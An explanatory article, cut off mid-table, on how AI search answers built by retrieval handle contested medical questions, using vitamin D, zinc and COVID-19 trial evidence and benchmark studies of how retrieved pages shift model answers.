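# How Reliable Are AI-Retrieved Answers to Contested Medical Questions?

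## What does an AI system do with a health question on which the evidence is mixed?

An AI-retrieved answer is one that a language model writes using documents fetched by a search engine. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Google places such answers above its search results, and ChatGPT and other chatbots write them when they search the web. People with health questions used to choose from a list of links, but now they often get a paragraph based on sources that software has chosen for them.

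A short answer from an AI system is mostly a convenience when a question has one known answer, but many medical questions do not. For example, researchers have run dozens of trials on whether vitamin D prevents colds, and successive pooled analyses have moved from a small protective effect towards no clear effect. An AI system may answer this question in one or two hundred words. It produces that answer in a series of steps, and each step can lose some of the disagreement in the evidence.

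### From the question to the paragraph

The system rarely searches for exactly what the person typed. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries and may send narrower ones after looking at the results. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8, and ChatGPT might search "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Google's guide for website owners describes a similar method called query fan-out, in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at once. In Google's example, a question about a weedy lawn also leads to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

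The way ChatGPT rewrites a question could tilt a medical search. To take two made-up but plausible rewrites, "Vitamin D respiratory infection trials" leads to research, while "Best vitamin D dose for colds" leads to pages that assume vitamin D helps. ChatGPT may also use saved memories when it rewrites, so that a vegan who asks for restaurants gets a search for vegan restaurants. This might help with vitamin D, since someone who has mentioned a deficiency has a different question from someone without one.

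The rewritten queries go to an index, the search engine's stored record of the pages it has crawled. The search cannot find evidence outside the index. In June 2026, Google also began testing a switch that lets sites withdraw from its AI answers without affecting their place in ordinary search, as described in its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

Some publishers had already opted out of Gemini, Google's chatbot, by December 2025. That month, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews (the machine-written summaries above Google's results) and Gemini. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that the other two cited regularly, including Nature, Wiley and ScienceDirect, which host a large share of medical journals. All 21 block Google-Extended, the setting that lets a site keep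 its content out of Gemini. The block does not apply to AI Overviews, but they also cited blocking sites less often than ordinary search did.

Paywalls also limit the evidence an AI system can use. NHS Knowledge and Library Services, which supports evidence searches in England's health service, had 13 volunteers test Google's AI Overviews and concluded that the tool cannot access subscription resources such as BMJ Best Practice. If a review of vitamin D trials has a free abstract but a paywalled full text, an AI answer may include the headline result but omit the details on doses and age groups.

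Next the system ranks what it has found. Companies publish little about how they do this, but Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, built a research system and described all of it. They took 1,476 medicines, asked six patient questions about each, searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and kept up to 20 abstracts per question. Each abstract then got a score:

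score = 0.7 × (0.7 × R − 0.3 × D) + 0.3 × N

R measures how closely the abstract matches the question in meaning. D measures how closely the abstract matches the most similar other abstract, and so penalises repetition. N runs from 0 for the oldest abstract in the pool to nearly 1 for the newest. The five abstracts with the highest scores went to the language model.

The score doesn't reflect the type of study an abstract reports. Citation counts helped select the pool of 20, but after that a new trial with 60 participants can rank above an older analysis of 40 trials simply because its wording is closer to the question. Google's ranking uses more signals, including some about quality, but a good page can still describe a weak study.

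Readers also cannot reconstruct the choice from the links further down the screen. Grossman and colleagues found that an AI Overview and the ordinary first page shared on average only 18% of their combined sources. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that 29.8% of the sites cited in the overviews did not appear on the first page. The cited sites scored as more credible on average than the first-page sites, so the problem here is less the quality of the sources than the difficulty of seeing what information the model had.

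The model usually receives a set of passages rather than whole pages. Google describes how this works for AI Overviews in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which the search-industry journalist Schwartz (2026) quotes at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google's system checks the ranked results for relevance and then gives the model snippets from them.

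Qualifications are easily lost at this point. A review may report a benefit in one sentence and, two paragraphs later, limit it to people who took small daily doses. Only the first sentence looks like an answer to "Does vitamin D prevent colds?", so a system that selects for relevance will tend to keep that one. Dates are easily lost too, because they usually appear at the top of the page, outside the passage. One of the NHS testers saw something similar when AI Mode, Google's conversational search, apparently consulted nursing guidance on safe staffing but left useful points out of its answer.

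The number of sources is also small. In the study by Grossman and colleagues, AI Overviews had about nine sources on average, and Gemini's answers had about ten. Nine sources can represent dozens of trials well if one of them is a sound review, but they can also all be news stories about the same trial.

Javadi and colleagues tested the effect of contradictory passages by giving five open models, all small by current standards, either the five best-ranked abstracts or the five that conflicted most with the rest of the pool. They report that scores fell by 18.2% with the conflicting set, but the average score in their own table falls by about 13%, from 0.131 to 0.114. When the researchers chose the five least contradictory abstracts, the average was 0.118, so about three quarters of the fall seems to come from leaving out the best-ranked abstracts and the rest from contradiction. The scores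 also measure how many words an answer shares with an official Australian medicine leaflet, which is a poor measure of whether the answer is right. The experiment is useful for showing how the pipeline works, but it provides little evidence about how a strong model copes with conflict.

The model answers in a few sentences, and the first matters most. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate-style questions in their study, such as whether doctors should use AI for diagnosis. On these questions, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some of the overviews may have given the other side further down, but a reader who sees "Yes" followed by an explanation has reason to stop there.

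The system adds links last. Google says the model cites pages that support what it has written. Xu and colleagues broke their overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% had no counterpart in the text that the researchers' software could retrieve, so that figure may slightly overstate the problem. OpenAI warns that citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect".

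For a question like the one about vitamin D, though, the more worrying failure is omission. An answer can leave out a review that reached the opposite conclusion, and no citation check would catch this, because every sentence in the answer can still match its source.

The answer also varies between runs. Grossman and colleagues sent Google the same query twice at the same moment, and the two AI Overviews shared an average of 66% of their combined sources, compared with 78% for ordinary results. When the NHS testers repeated a question word for word, the summaries differed in detail and references. A good answer to one person's question about vitamin D therefore does not guarantee that the next person who asks will get the same one.

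### Which system is answering

Not every answer box goes through all these steps. The oldest type is the featured snippet, which Google describes as a little piece of a website that helps answer the question. Because no model rewrites the text, the reader gets one source's words and only its side, but can see which source it is.

An AI Overview is new text based on several sources. Google's systems determine when one appears. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other queries. In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google tells users that they cannot turn the feature off, though they can hide it after a search with a "Web" filter. It also warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

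A chatbot with search, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or AI Mode, works in much the same way but lets the user ask further questions. It may also skip the search, though the user can ask for one. ChatGPT searches automatically when it classes a question as one that would benefit from current information, so it may not search for an answer about vitamin D and colds. Without a search, it answers from what it learned in training. That answer can be good, but it may reflect the evidence as it stood a year or two ago, with no source passage for the reader to check.

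These types are becoming harder to tell apart. Schwartz (2026) reported in August, in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, that some AI Overviews now expand into something close to AI Mode on the main results page. In November Google stopped naming the model in AI Mode's header and gave Pro subscribers Gemini 4 Carbon, a model previously limited to Ultra subscribers, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*. Two people can ask the same question in what looks like the same product and get answers from different models. Because the products keep changing, any study of "AI Overviews" describes the product as it stood in a particular month.

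Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*, noted that Google also merged its documentation pages for site owners at the start of December and added a request that they correct errors and update pages "when information changes". This is sensible advice, and it shows how much the answers depend on site owners maintaining their pages, though nobody is required to revise, for example, a vitamin D page from 2017.

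### Three kinds of question

Whether any of this amounts to an error depends on the question.

Some health questions have settled answers that hardly anyone disputes. For example, a severe lack of vitamin D causes rickets in children. Other questions are settled among researchers, but false claims about them circulate widely. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism, but the claim that it does appears on many web pages. This makes retrieval riskier, even though the right answer is just as clear.

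Whether vitamin D helps with colds is a contested medical question, meaning one on which competent studies or expert reviewers disagree, or on which the evidence is too weak for a firm answer.

Accuracy is easy to define for settled questions, whether or not false claims surround them. A tester writes down the correct answer and counts how many of the system's answers match it. A contested question has no obvious correct answer to write down. "Yes, slightly" and "probably not" might both be defensible readings of the same trials. A tester who uses one review's conclusion as the answer key is measuring agreement with that review as of its publication date.

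Vitamin D either prevents some colds or it doesn't, so one of the two answers must be wrong, but nobody knows which. A tester can still check whether an answer describes the evidence correctly, including the state of disagreement. An answer key that said only "the evidence is mixed" would be correct but nearly useless, because the same words fit a treatment that may halve the risk and one that may reduce it by 2%.

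Reducing one of the two typical mistakes can also increase the other. A one-sided answer reports one side of a real disagreement as if it were the whole evidence. False balance presents a weak or refuted position as the equal of a well-supported one. A model instructed always to give both sides will do better on vitamin D and worse on vaccines and autism, while one instructed to follow the consensus may do the reverse. Google takes the second approach with featured snippets, which should not contradict well-established or expert consensus on medical topics. This policy gives clear guidance on vaccines but almost none on vitamin D and colds, because there is no consensus to follow.

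### Reading the evidence

To judge an answer to a contested question, a reader needs a few terms.

In an observational study, researchers record what people do and what happens to them. People with low vitamin D may catch more colds, but they may also be older, be ill more often or spend less time outdoors, and any of these could be the real cause. A randomised trial addresses this problem by randomly assigning people to take the vitamin or a dummy pill, so any other differences between the groups at the start are due to chance.

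A systematic review gathers all the research on a question by a stated method and assesses its quality. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, is a leading publisher of such reviews. Many include a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies into one estimate and gives the more precise studies more weight. The pooled estimate is less meaningful when the studies are very different. If half the trials gave schoolchildren a small daily dose and the other half gave pensioners a large monthly one, the average may not describe the effect on either group.

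Results often come as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In an invented trial with 1,000 people in each group, 400 people on the dummy pill catch a cold and 600 do not, so the odds are 0.67. On the real pill, 380 catch one and 620 do not, so the odds are 0.61. The odds ratio is 0.92, meaning the odds are 8% lower with the real pill, although the number of colds is only 5% lower (380 instead of 400).

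The trial's 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.77 to 1.10. That means anything from about 61 fewer colds per 1,000 people to about 23 more. Because the range includes 1, which would mean no difference, researchers would report "no significant effect".

Readers often take this phrase to mean that the trial showed the pill has no effect, which is wrong. Suppose a second trial has ten times as many people and the same proportions of colds. The odds ratio is again 0.92, but the interval shrinks to between 0.87 and 0.97, so the same effect is now "significant". A newspaper could report that the second trial had overturned the first, even though both found the same effect.

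Showing that a treatment has no worthwhile effect requires a narrow confidence interval around 1. If 4,000 out of 10,000 people had caught colds in each group, the interval would run from 0.94 to 1.06, which rules out any benefit larger than about 14 fewer colds per 1,000 people. Statistics cannot determine whether a benefit of that size would justify taking a daily pill. A model that shortens "no significant effect" to "does not work" presents uncertainty about the pill as a finding that it is ineffective.

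A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so a badly run trial can still produce a narrow one. Reviewers therefore also rate the certainty of evidence, meaning how far an estimate can be trusted. Many use GRADE, a scale with four levels from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials had flaws, disagreed with one another, were too small, or studied people or outcomes that don't match the question, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished.

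### What a good answer contains

Even when nobody knows the truth, an answer to a contested question should include the direction and size of the effect, the certainty and date of the evidence, whom the result applies to, and who disagrees. It can still favor one side if it gives the reasons.

An answer can meet this demanding standard and still be short enough to read on a phone. If the first invented trial were the only evidence, an answer could read: "In healthy adults this pill may prevent about 20 colds per 1,000 people over a winter, but the result is consistent with anything from 61 fewer colds to 23 more. Certainty is low. The evidence dates from 2025 and includes no children. One expert panel recommends the pill, and another sees no reason to." That is under 60 words, shorter than many answers that leave out most of this information.

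## What is known about vitamin D, zinc and viral infection?

Vitamin D supplements may prevent a few respiratory infections, or none. Zinc seems to do little to prevent colds. It may shorten them, but trial results vary so widely that the size of any benefit is very uncertain. Researchers describe the same trials quite differently, and most of their reasons are based on a few numbers.

Researchers had good reason to test vitamin D. In laboratory studies, substances that the body makes from it support immune defences against respiratory viruses, and in observational studies, people with low blood levels have more infections. Neither finding shows that taking vitamin D helps, and randomised trials gave mixed results from early on. Of the five meta-analyses published before 2017, two found significant protection and three did not, according to *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory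 tract infections* (Martineau, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2017).

### Three pooled analyses of vitamin D

The main estimates come from three meta-analyses published over eight years by overlapping teams led from Queen Mary University of London. All three counted people who had at least one acute respiratory infection, from a cold to pneumonia, during a trial.

In 2017 Martineau and colleagues obtained individual records for 10,933 people in 25 trials. The odds ratio for respiratory infection with vitamin D was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.96). They concluded that vitamin D protects against respiratory infection and rated the evidence as high quality.

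Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues (2021), in *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections*, added another 21 eligible trials that had finished by May 2020, this time using totals from each trial instead of individual records. The odds ratio was 0.92 (0.86 to 0.99). They still reported that vitamin D reduced the risk, but only slightly.

Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues (2025) then published an update under the same title. The odds ratio was now 0.94 (0.88 to 1.00). The upper limit was just above 1 before rounding, so they reported no statistically significant protection.

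If 60 in 100 people fall ill without vitamin D, their odds of illness are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.94 lowers the odds to 1.41 (1.5 × 0.94), so about 58.5 in 100 would fall ill with vitamin D (1.41 / 2.41 = 0.585). The interval runs from about 57 to 60 people. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each analysis.

| Analysis | Placebo-controlled trials | People | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Ill per 100 with vitamin D, if 60 without |
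|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martineau and colleagues, 2017 | 25 | 10,933 | 0.88 (0.81–0.96) | 56.9 (54.9–59.0) |
| Jolliffe and colleagues, 2021 | 37 | 46,166 | 0.92 (0.86–0.99) | 58.0 (56.3–59.8) |
| Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025 | 40 | 61,589 | 0.94 (0.88–1.00) | 58.5 (56.9–60.0) |

Between 2021 and 2025 the estimate changed by about half a person in 100, while the conclusion went from "reduced the risk" to "no statistically significant protection". The headlines changed even more. In 2021 the Usher Institute, a health research centre in Edinburgh, announced that vitamin D "reduces the risk" of these infections, and in 2025 the medical news service MIMS wrote that it "offers no protection". The 2025 headline is too strong, because that year's interval still includes a benefit of three fewer people ill in every 100. The interval also includes no benefit, so the 2021 headline looks overconfident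 in hindsight.

Sources differ on how many trials produced the 2021 estimate of 0.92. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, gives 43, while the 2025 abstract gives 37. According to a flowchart in the published version of the 2025 paper, the researchers had data from 43 trials, but six of these compared a higher dose with a lower one and had no placebo group, so the estimate comes from the other 37. In 2021, 46 trials were eligible, including three that supplied no data. The 2025 update also has 46 trials, but this is a coincidence.

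### What the new trials added

The 2025 update added three trials, one of which supplied 98% of the new participants. In that trial, 15,804 older adults in the United States received either 2,000 international units (IU) of vitamin D or a placebo daily for a year. The other two enrolled 248 preschool children in Taiwan and 34 healthcare workers in Canada. Three more eligible trials, with a total of 3,252 participants, did not contribute data. Jolliffe and colleagues note that at least one trial missing from their analysis had reported a protective effect, so its absence may have shifted their result towards no difference.

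The large American trial is good evidence about people like its participants, few of whom were short of vitamin D. Doctors measure vitamin D status by the blood level of 25-hydroxyvitamin D. The average level at the start of the trial was 77 nanomoles per litre (nmol/L), and only about 1% of participants were below 25 nmol/L, the usual threshold for profound deficiency. The trial provides very little evidence about children or people with a serious deficiency.

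None of the new trials used the dose that had looked best, the equivalent of 400 to 1,000 IU a day. The odds ratio for that dose was 0.70 (0.55 to 0.89) in both 2021 and 2025, because both figures come from the same ten trials. A reader told that new evidence has overturned the earlier finding might wrongly assume that somebody had repeated those trials and failed to get the same result.

### Does vitamin D help some people more than others?

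If vitamin D corrects a shortage, it should help people who have one, and the 2017 analysis seemed to show that it does. Among people with levels below 25 nmol/L who took daily or weekly doses, the odds ratio was 0.30 (0.17 to 0.53). If 60 out of 100 such people would otherwise fall ill, that ratio would reduce the number to 31.

The 2025 analysis did not reproduce this result. Its odds ratio for people below 25 nmol/L was 0.98 (0.80 to 1.20). The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the later one also includes people who took large monthly doses. But about three quarters of the 3,806 people in the later group came from a single trial of Mongolian schoolchildren who took weekly doses, so different dosing cannot explain much of the change. The 2017 figure was probably a large overestimate, though the newer interval is still compatible with a modest benefit.

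Other subgroups held up better. In 2025 Jolliffe and colleagues still found significant protection in four of them:

- children aged 1 to 15 (odds ratio 0.74)
- trials with daily doses (0.84)
- trials giving 400 to 1,000 IU a day (0.70)
- trials lasting a year or less (0.85)

It may be right for a child to take a small daily dose through the winter, but the subgroup results don't establish this. A significant result in one subgroup and a non-significant one in another do not show that the two differ. That takes a direct comparison, and when the researchers made one, none of the differences was statistically significant. According to a summary box in the published paper, there was no significant protection "either overall or in subgroup analyses". This contradicts the paper's own results, but the researchers may have meant that no subgroup differed reliably from the rest, which is true.

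The lower dose may work better, or it may only appear to because small trials tend to report larger effects. The ten trials that gave 400 to 1,000 IU had an average of about 230 participants each. The 19 trials that gave 1,001 to 2,000 IU had an average of about 2,600 each, and their odds ratio was 0.97.

### The lopsided funnel

Reviewers look for this problem with a funnel plot, which plots each trial's result against its precision. Small trials are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely, while those of large trials should cluster near the average. If nothing is wrong, the results scatter about evenly on both sides of the average, forming an upside-down funnel.

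The vitamin D funnel plot leans to the left, the side that favours the supplement, because there are too few small trials with disappointing results to balance those with impressive benefits. A statistical test for lopsidedness gave a p-value of 0.007 in 2021 and 0.002 in 2025, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers may have left disappointing small trials unpublished, or the small trials may really have had larger effects, perhaps because they enrolled different people or used different doses. The plot cannot show which explanation is right. Because disappointing trials may have gone unpublished, Jolliffe and colleagues lowered their rating of the evidence to moderate.

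In the raw counts from the 2025 analysis, 48.9% of people on vitamin D had an infection, compared with 49.6% of people on placebo, a difference of about 7 per 1,000. An odds ratio of 0.94 would imply a difference of about 15 per 1,000. Most of the discrepancy between these figures probably comes from the statistical method, a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial and so gives small trials more weight, and huge trials less, than their size would suggest.

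The gap between the raw figures and the pooled estimate is even wider in the trials with daily doses. The raw infection rates are 23.6% with vitamin D and 24.2% in the control groups, but the odds ratio of 0.84 implies a fall from 24.2% to about 21%. The large American trial enrolled about 70% of the people in the daily-dose trials. Raw totals are no substitute for the pooled estimate, because they mix trials with very different infection rates. Still, they give anyone who suspects that the small trials overstate the benefit a reason to think the true effect is smaller than the odds ratio of 0.94 suggests.

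### Vitamin D after a COVID-19 diagnosis

The pandemic raised a different question of whether vitamin D helps people who already have COVID-19. In *The Journal of Nutrition*, researchers on the large VIVID trial described the earlier evidence as inconsistent. In a passage quoted in CIDRAP's *Vitamin D supplements don't cut COVID health care use, symptom severity*, they wrote that some small trials had suggested a benefit, but there were concerns about how well balanced those trials' groups were, and several larger trials had found no benefit.

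Ganmaa, Cook and colleagues published the VIVID trial in March 2026 as *A Randomized Trial of Vitamin D Supplementation and COVID-19 Clinical Outcomes*. They enrolled 1,747 adults in the United States and Mongolia who had just tested positive for COVID-19. Half took 9,600 IU of vitamin D a day for two days and then 3,200 IU a day for four weeks, and the others took a placebo. The primary outcome, which the researchers chose in advance as the main test, was whether a person needed any healthcare visit or died within four weeks.

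This happened to 28% of the vitamin D group and 29% of the placebo group. The odds ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.24. If the rate without vitamin D is 29%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 23% to 34% with it. VIVID found no sign of a benefit, but it could not exclude a moderate benefit or harm. Virtual appointments counted as visits, so the result mostly reflects how often people sought care and is little evidence about deaths or severe illness. The trial also included 277 people who lived with the patients. Vitamin D did not significantly reduce their infections, but with so few people, only a large effect would have shown up.

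VIVID attracted more hopeful coverage because of a result on long COVID. The hospital group Mass General Brigham reported in its press release, *Trial Finds Vitamin D Supplements Don't Reduce COVID Severity*, that 21% of people who took their vitamin D as instructed still had at least one symptom after eight weeks, compared with 25% in the placebo group. It described the difference as having "borderline statistical significance". HealthDay reported that vitamin D may reduce the risk of long COVID, and Pharmacy Times gave the two percentages without mentioning that they covered only people who followed the regimen.

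That omission matters because random assignment does not guarantee that the people who keep taking their capsules are alike in both groups. People who feel very ill may stop taking them, for example, and may also be more likely to have lasting symptoms. In a blinded trial with few side effects, this might happen about equally in both groups, and the distortion would then be small. But comparing everyone assigned to each group is safer, and in that comparison Ganmaa and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the secondary outcomes they had specified in advance.

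Even among people who took the capsules, the odds ratio was 0.78, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.03. The p-value was about 0.08, meaning that a useless pill would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. If a trial of a useless pill measured five unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one such difference would be about one in three. VIVID also measured several outcomes, so it is unsurprising that one looked promising, although the exact chance would be different because real outcomes overlap.

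The long COVID result may still be true. AJMC's *Vitamin D Shows Potential to Reduce Long COVID Symptoms* (2026) reported that JoAnn Manson, the trial's senior author, wants larger trials to test it. Participants in VIVID typically started their capsules three days after a positive test, which may have been too late. Manson told AJMC that the ideal trial would give people vitamin D before they were infected.

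### Zinc and the common cold

Researchers have studied whether taking zinc regularly prevents colds and whether taking it when symptoms start shortens them. Cochrane's *Zinc for the prevention and treatment of the common cold*, published in 2024, is the most thorough review. It includes 34 trials with 8,526 participants, 15 on prevention and 19 on treatment. The search ended in May 2023, so later trials are not included.

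In the nine prevention trials that reported how many people caught a cold, the risk ratio was 0.93 (0.85 to 1.01). The reviewers concluded, with low certainty, that zinc may make little or no difference. This figure can't be compared directly with vitamin D's 0.94, because a risk ratio compares percentages and an odds ratio compares odds. If 60 people in 100 would normally catch a cold, zinc's risk ratio of 0.93 means about 56 would, whereas vitamin D's odds ratio of 0.94 means 58.5 would. The zinc estimate looks more favourable, but it could more easily be due to chance because it comes from 1,449 people, while the vitamin D estimate comes from more than 60,000.

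The treatment result is much more striking. In eight trials with 972 participants, colds were an average of 2.37 days shorter with zinc. A two-day reduction would be well worth having, but the confidence interval runs from half a day to more than four days, and the certainty of the evidence is again low.

The difficulty is that the trials disagree badly. Reviewers measure this disagreement with I², the share of the variation between trial results that chance does not explain. I² was 26% for vitamin D in 2025, but 97% for the length of colds treated with zinc. An average of the zinc trials is of limited use, because it seems that either some trials tested a far more effective treatment than the others or some were misleading.

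Many supporters of zinc blame the Cochrane review's results on its pooling of different products. Its trials used lozenges, tablets, capsules, syrups, powders and nasal products. The lozenges contained different zinc compounds, and doses of the most common one, zinc gluconate, ranged from 45 to 276 milligrams a day. If zinc works by dissolving slowly in the throat, a syrup that people swallow at once is a different treatment, and averaging the two could hide the benefit of an effective lozenge. The Cochrane reviewers partly agree, and list the widely different ways of giving zinc among the limitations of the evidence.

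This objection is reasonable but harder to act on than it sounds. There are only eight trials, so sorting them by compound and dose leaves two or three in each group. A reviewer who already knows the results can also choose a cut-off that makes one group look excellent. Settling the matter convincingly would take a large new trial of one well-specified lozenge.

The trials have other weaknesses. Treatment usually ended when participants reported feeling better, and some may have guessed that they were taking zinc because it often tastes unpleasant. Most of the studies either had funding with ties to industry or did not report their funding source. The better-supported finding about zinc as a treatment is that it has side effects. In 16 trials, people taking it were 34% more likely to have minor ones, such as stomach upset or a bad taste, and the reviewers had moderate certainty in that result.

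In an earlier Cochrane review, Singh and Das favoured zinc taken soon after symptoms begin. Cochrane withdrew the review in 2015 because of concerns about how they had calculated and analysed the data. Web pages and articles written before then may still cite it as the best available evidence.

Vitamin C has attracted similar enthusiasm, but the results are rather clearer. Hemilä and Chalker's 2013 Cochrane review found that taking it every day hardly changed how many people in the general population caught colds (risk ratio 0.97, 0.94 to 1.00). The exception was 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on exercises in extreme cold, whose risk of a cold was about half as high with vitamin C. Daily users did have slightly shorter colds, by about 8% in adults (roughly half a day of a week-long cold) and 14% in children. Starting vitamin C after symptoms appeared had no consistent effect.

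### Why reviewers still disagree

Some of the dispute over vitamin D is about how these trials were designed. In November 2026 an expert panel argued that conventional randomised trials are often poorly suited to testing nutrients. *Re-Evaluating Vitamin D Guidelines* (Grant, 2026) sets out the panel's view that vitamin D works once its blood level passes a threshold. If so, a trial that ignores people's starting levels and the levels they reach could miss a real benefit.

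This complaint fits the large American trial quite well, since most of its participants already had plenty of vitamin D. People in placebo groups can also buy supplements, which would shrink any difference between groups. The complaint fits the Mongolian trial less well, because those children began with an average level of 30 nmol/L and supplements raised it to 77. If crossing a threshold prevented many infections, the effect should have appeared there, yet the people with profound deficiency, most of whom came from that trial, had an odds ratio of 0.98. The panel's paper is also a narrative review, a format with no fixed rule for choosing which studies to discuss. If guideline writers gave less weight to randomised trials, they would have to rely more on observational studies, in which low vitamin D may be only a sign of poor health.

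Disagreement also arises because the trials defined infection differently. Some vitamin D trials relied on people reporting their own colds, while others required a laboratory test for influenza or an X-ray showing pneumonia. One counted ear infections in toddlers. Someone who asks an AI system about "viruses" has probably not decided which of these they mean.

The 2025 vitamin D result had a p-value of 0.057, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It came from a random-effects model, which Jolliffe and colleagues had planned to use as their main analysis. They also ran a fixed-effect model, which assumes that all trials share one true effect and therefore gives large trials more weight. This model estimated a smaller benefit, with an odds ratio of 0.96, but the result was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.047. They were right to keep to their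 planned analysis, but the fixed-effect result shows that it should matter little whether a p-value falls just above or just below 0.05.

Reviewers who accept the estimate of 0.94 can still disagree about what to recommend. If 60 in 100 people would fall ill without vitamin D, about 67 people would need to take it for one of them to avoid infection during a trial, and the trials lasted from seven weeks to five years. The supplement is cheap, and the trials found no increase in serious side effects. One doctor may reasonably think the benefit justifies a daily pill, while another may think it is too small and uncertain.

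## How can one retrieved passage make an answer one-sided?

A retrieved passage can be accurate and still lead to a one-sided answer, because it usually covers only part of the evidence. This can happen even with a single study. Take VIVID, the trial of vitamin D in people with COVID-19. Suppose someone asks "Does vitamin D help with COVID?" and the system retrieves one of these two passages, both condensed from pages about the trial:

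- **Main result:** In a randomised trial of 1,747 adults with COVID-19, high-dose vitamin D did not reduce healthcare visits or the severity of symptoms.
- **Long COVID:** In a large randomised trial, 21% of people who took vitamin D as instructed still had symptoms at eight weeks, compared with 25% of people on a placebo.

A model will probably answer no if it reads only the main result and yes if it reads only the long COVID passage. Both passages are accurate, but the main-result passage leaves out long COVID and the confidence interval, which allowed for a moderate benefit or harm. The long COVID passage doesn't mention that the trial's main result was negative, that the difference was not statistically significant, or that the comparison ignores people who stopped taking their capsules. Neither is much help to someone deciding whether to take vitamin D before catching the virus.

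Real pages about VIVID could easily yield passages like these. CIDRAP put only negative findings in its headline and gave the long COVID result further down. HealthDay (2026) opened with the negative findings but closed with advice: "Maintaining healthy levels of vitamin D may help prevent the brain fog and fatigue" that can follow an infection. VIVID didn't test this advice. The researchers gave high doses for four weeks to people who already had COVID-19, more than half of whom were not short of vitamin D.

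Neuroscience News' *Can High-Dose Vitamin D Prevent Long-COVID Cognitive Decline?* describes the same result in two opposite ways. The summary at the top of the page describes a significant "signal" for preventing long COVID, while the journal abstract at the bottom calls it a "nonsignificant trend". The word "significant" may have its everyday meaning in the summary, but a model could easily take it as the statistical term. The two descriptions are about a thousand words apart, so a short passage would include only one of them.

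Passages in research systems are often much shorter than that. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) cut each web page to the passage that best matched the question, about 365 words on average. Public products may use longer or shorter passages. A qualification is least likely to be separated from a claim when both are in the same sentence. AJMC's *Vitamin D and Long COVID Insights* (2026), for example, reports in one sentence that vitamin D may reduce long COVID and that the result was not statistically significant.

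The two VIVID passages don't contradict each other, because they describe different outcomes. Wan and colleagues found similar cases in real search results. For example, among pages about whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, one warned about erythritol and another was reassuring about xylitol. A model could report both facts, but only if it had received both passages.

### A benchmark of paired web pages

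To measure how much a single page can change an answer, researchers need many questions, each with pages supporting opposing answers. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions and pages from the Health Misinformation Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search-engine evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. Experts had recorded a factual answer to each of the track's questions and linked it to scientific evidence, and assessors had labelled web pages by the answer they supported.

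The researchers started with 130 questions from three years of the track. They kept those with yes-or-no labels and pages on both sides, and then matched opposing pages into pairs, using each page only once. This left 81 questions and 920 pairs, or about 11 pairs per question. Each model answered in five conditions:

- with no page
- with the correct page
- with the incorrect page
- with both pages, the correct one first
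- with both pages, the incorrect one first

Most of the questions are ones people might type into a search engine, such as "Does Vitamin C prevent colds?", "Are vaccines linked to autism?" and "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?" The pages come from old web crawls, date from 2012 to 2019, and range from 23 words to more than 30,000. Healthline and WebMD are among the ten most common sites, but so are two sites about radiation from phones and other devices.

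In this benchmark, a "correct" page is one that agrees with the recorded answer. One question asks whether coffee can help people lose weight. The recorded answer is "yes", based on a meta-analysis which found that caffeine "might promote" weight loss. The page labelled correct recommends green coffee for weight loss, and the page labelled incorrect ridicules the idea, though a cautious doctor might well prefer the second page.

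Every prompt that included a page also included an instruction to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", meaning the supplied text, so a model that repeated an incorrect page was following its instructions. The benchmark measures how far a page can override what a model learned in training, but not whether the model would have relied on the page without being told to.

GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, was the strongest model Zhang and colleagues tested. It got 77.5% of answers right with no page, 97.5% with the correct page and 64.5% with the incorrect one. The recorded answer is "no" in 73.5% of the pairs, so always answering "no" would have scored higher than GPT-4o did with an incorrect page. With both pages, GPT-4o scored 94.5% when the correct page came first and 81.1% when the incorrect page came first.

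### Six newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model. In May 2026, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (*When Evidence Conflicts*) ran the same test on six open-weight models, which anyone can download. All six are small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table gives their average results next to GPT-4o's. The confidence gap is the average difference between how sure the six models were and how often they were right.

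| Pages supplied | Six small models: mean accuracy (range) | Six small models: mean confidence gap | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% (76.3–87.2) | 15 points | 77.5% |
| Correct page | 91.6% (82.8–95.2) | 6 points | 97.5% |
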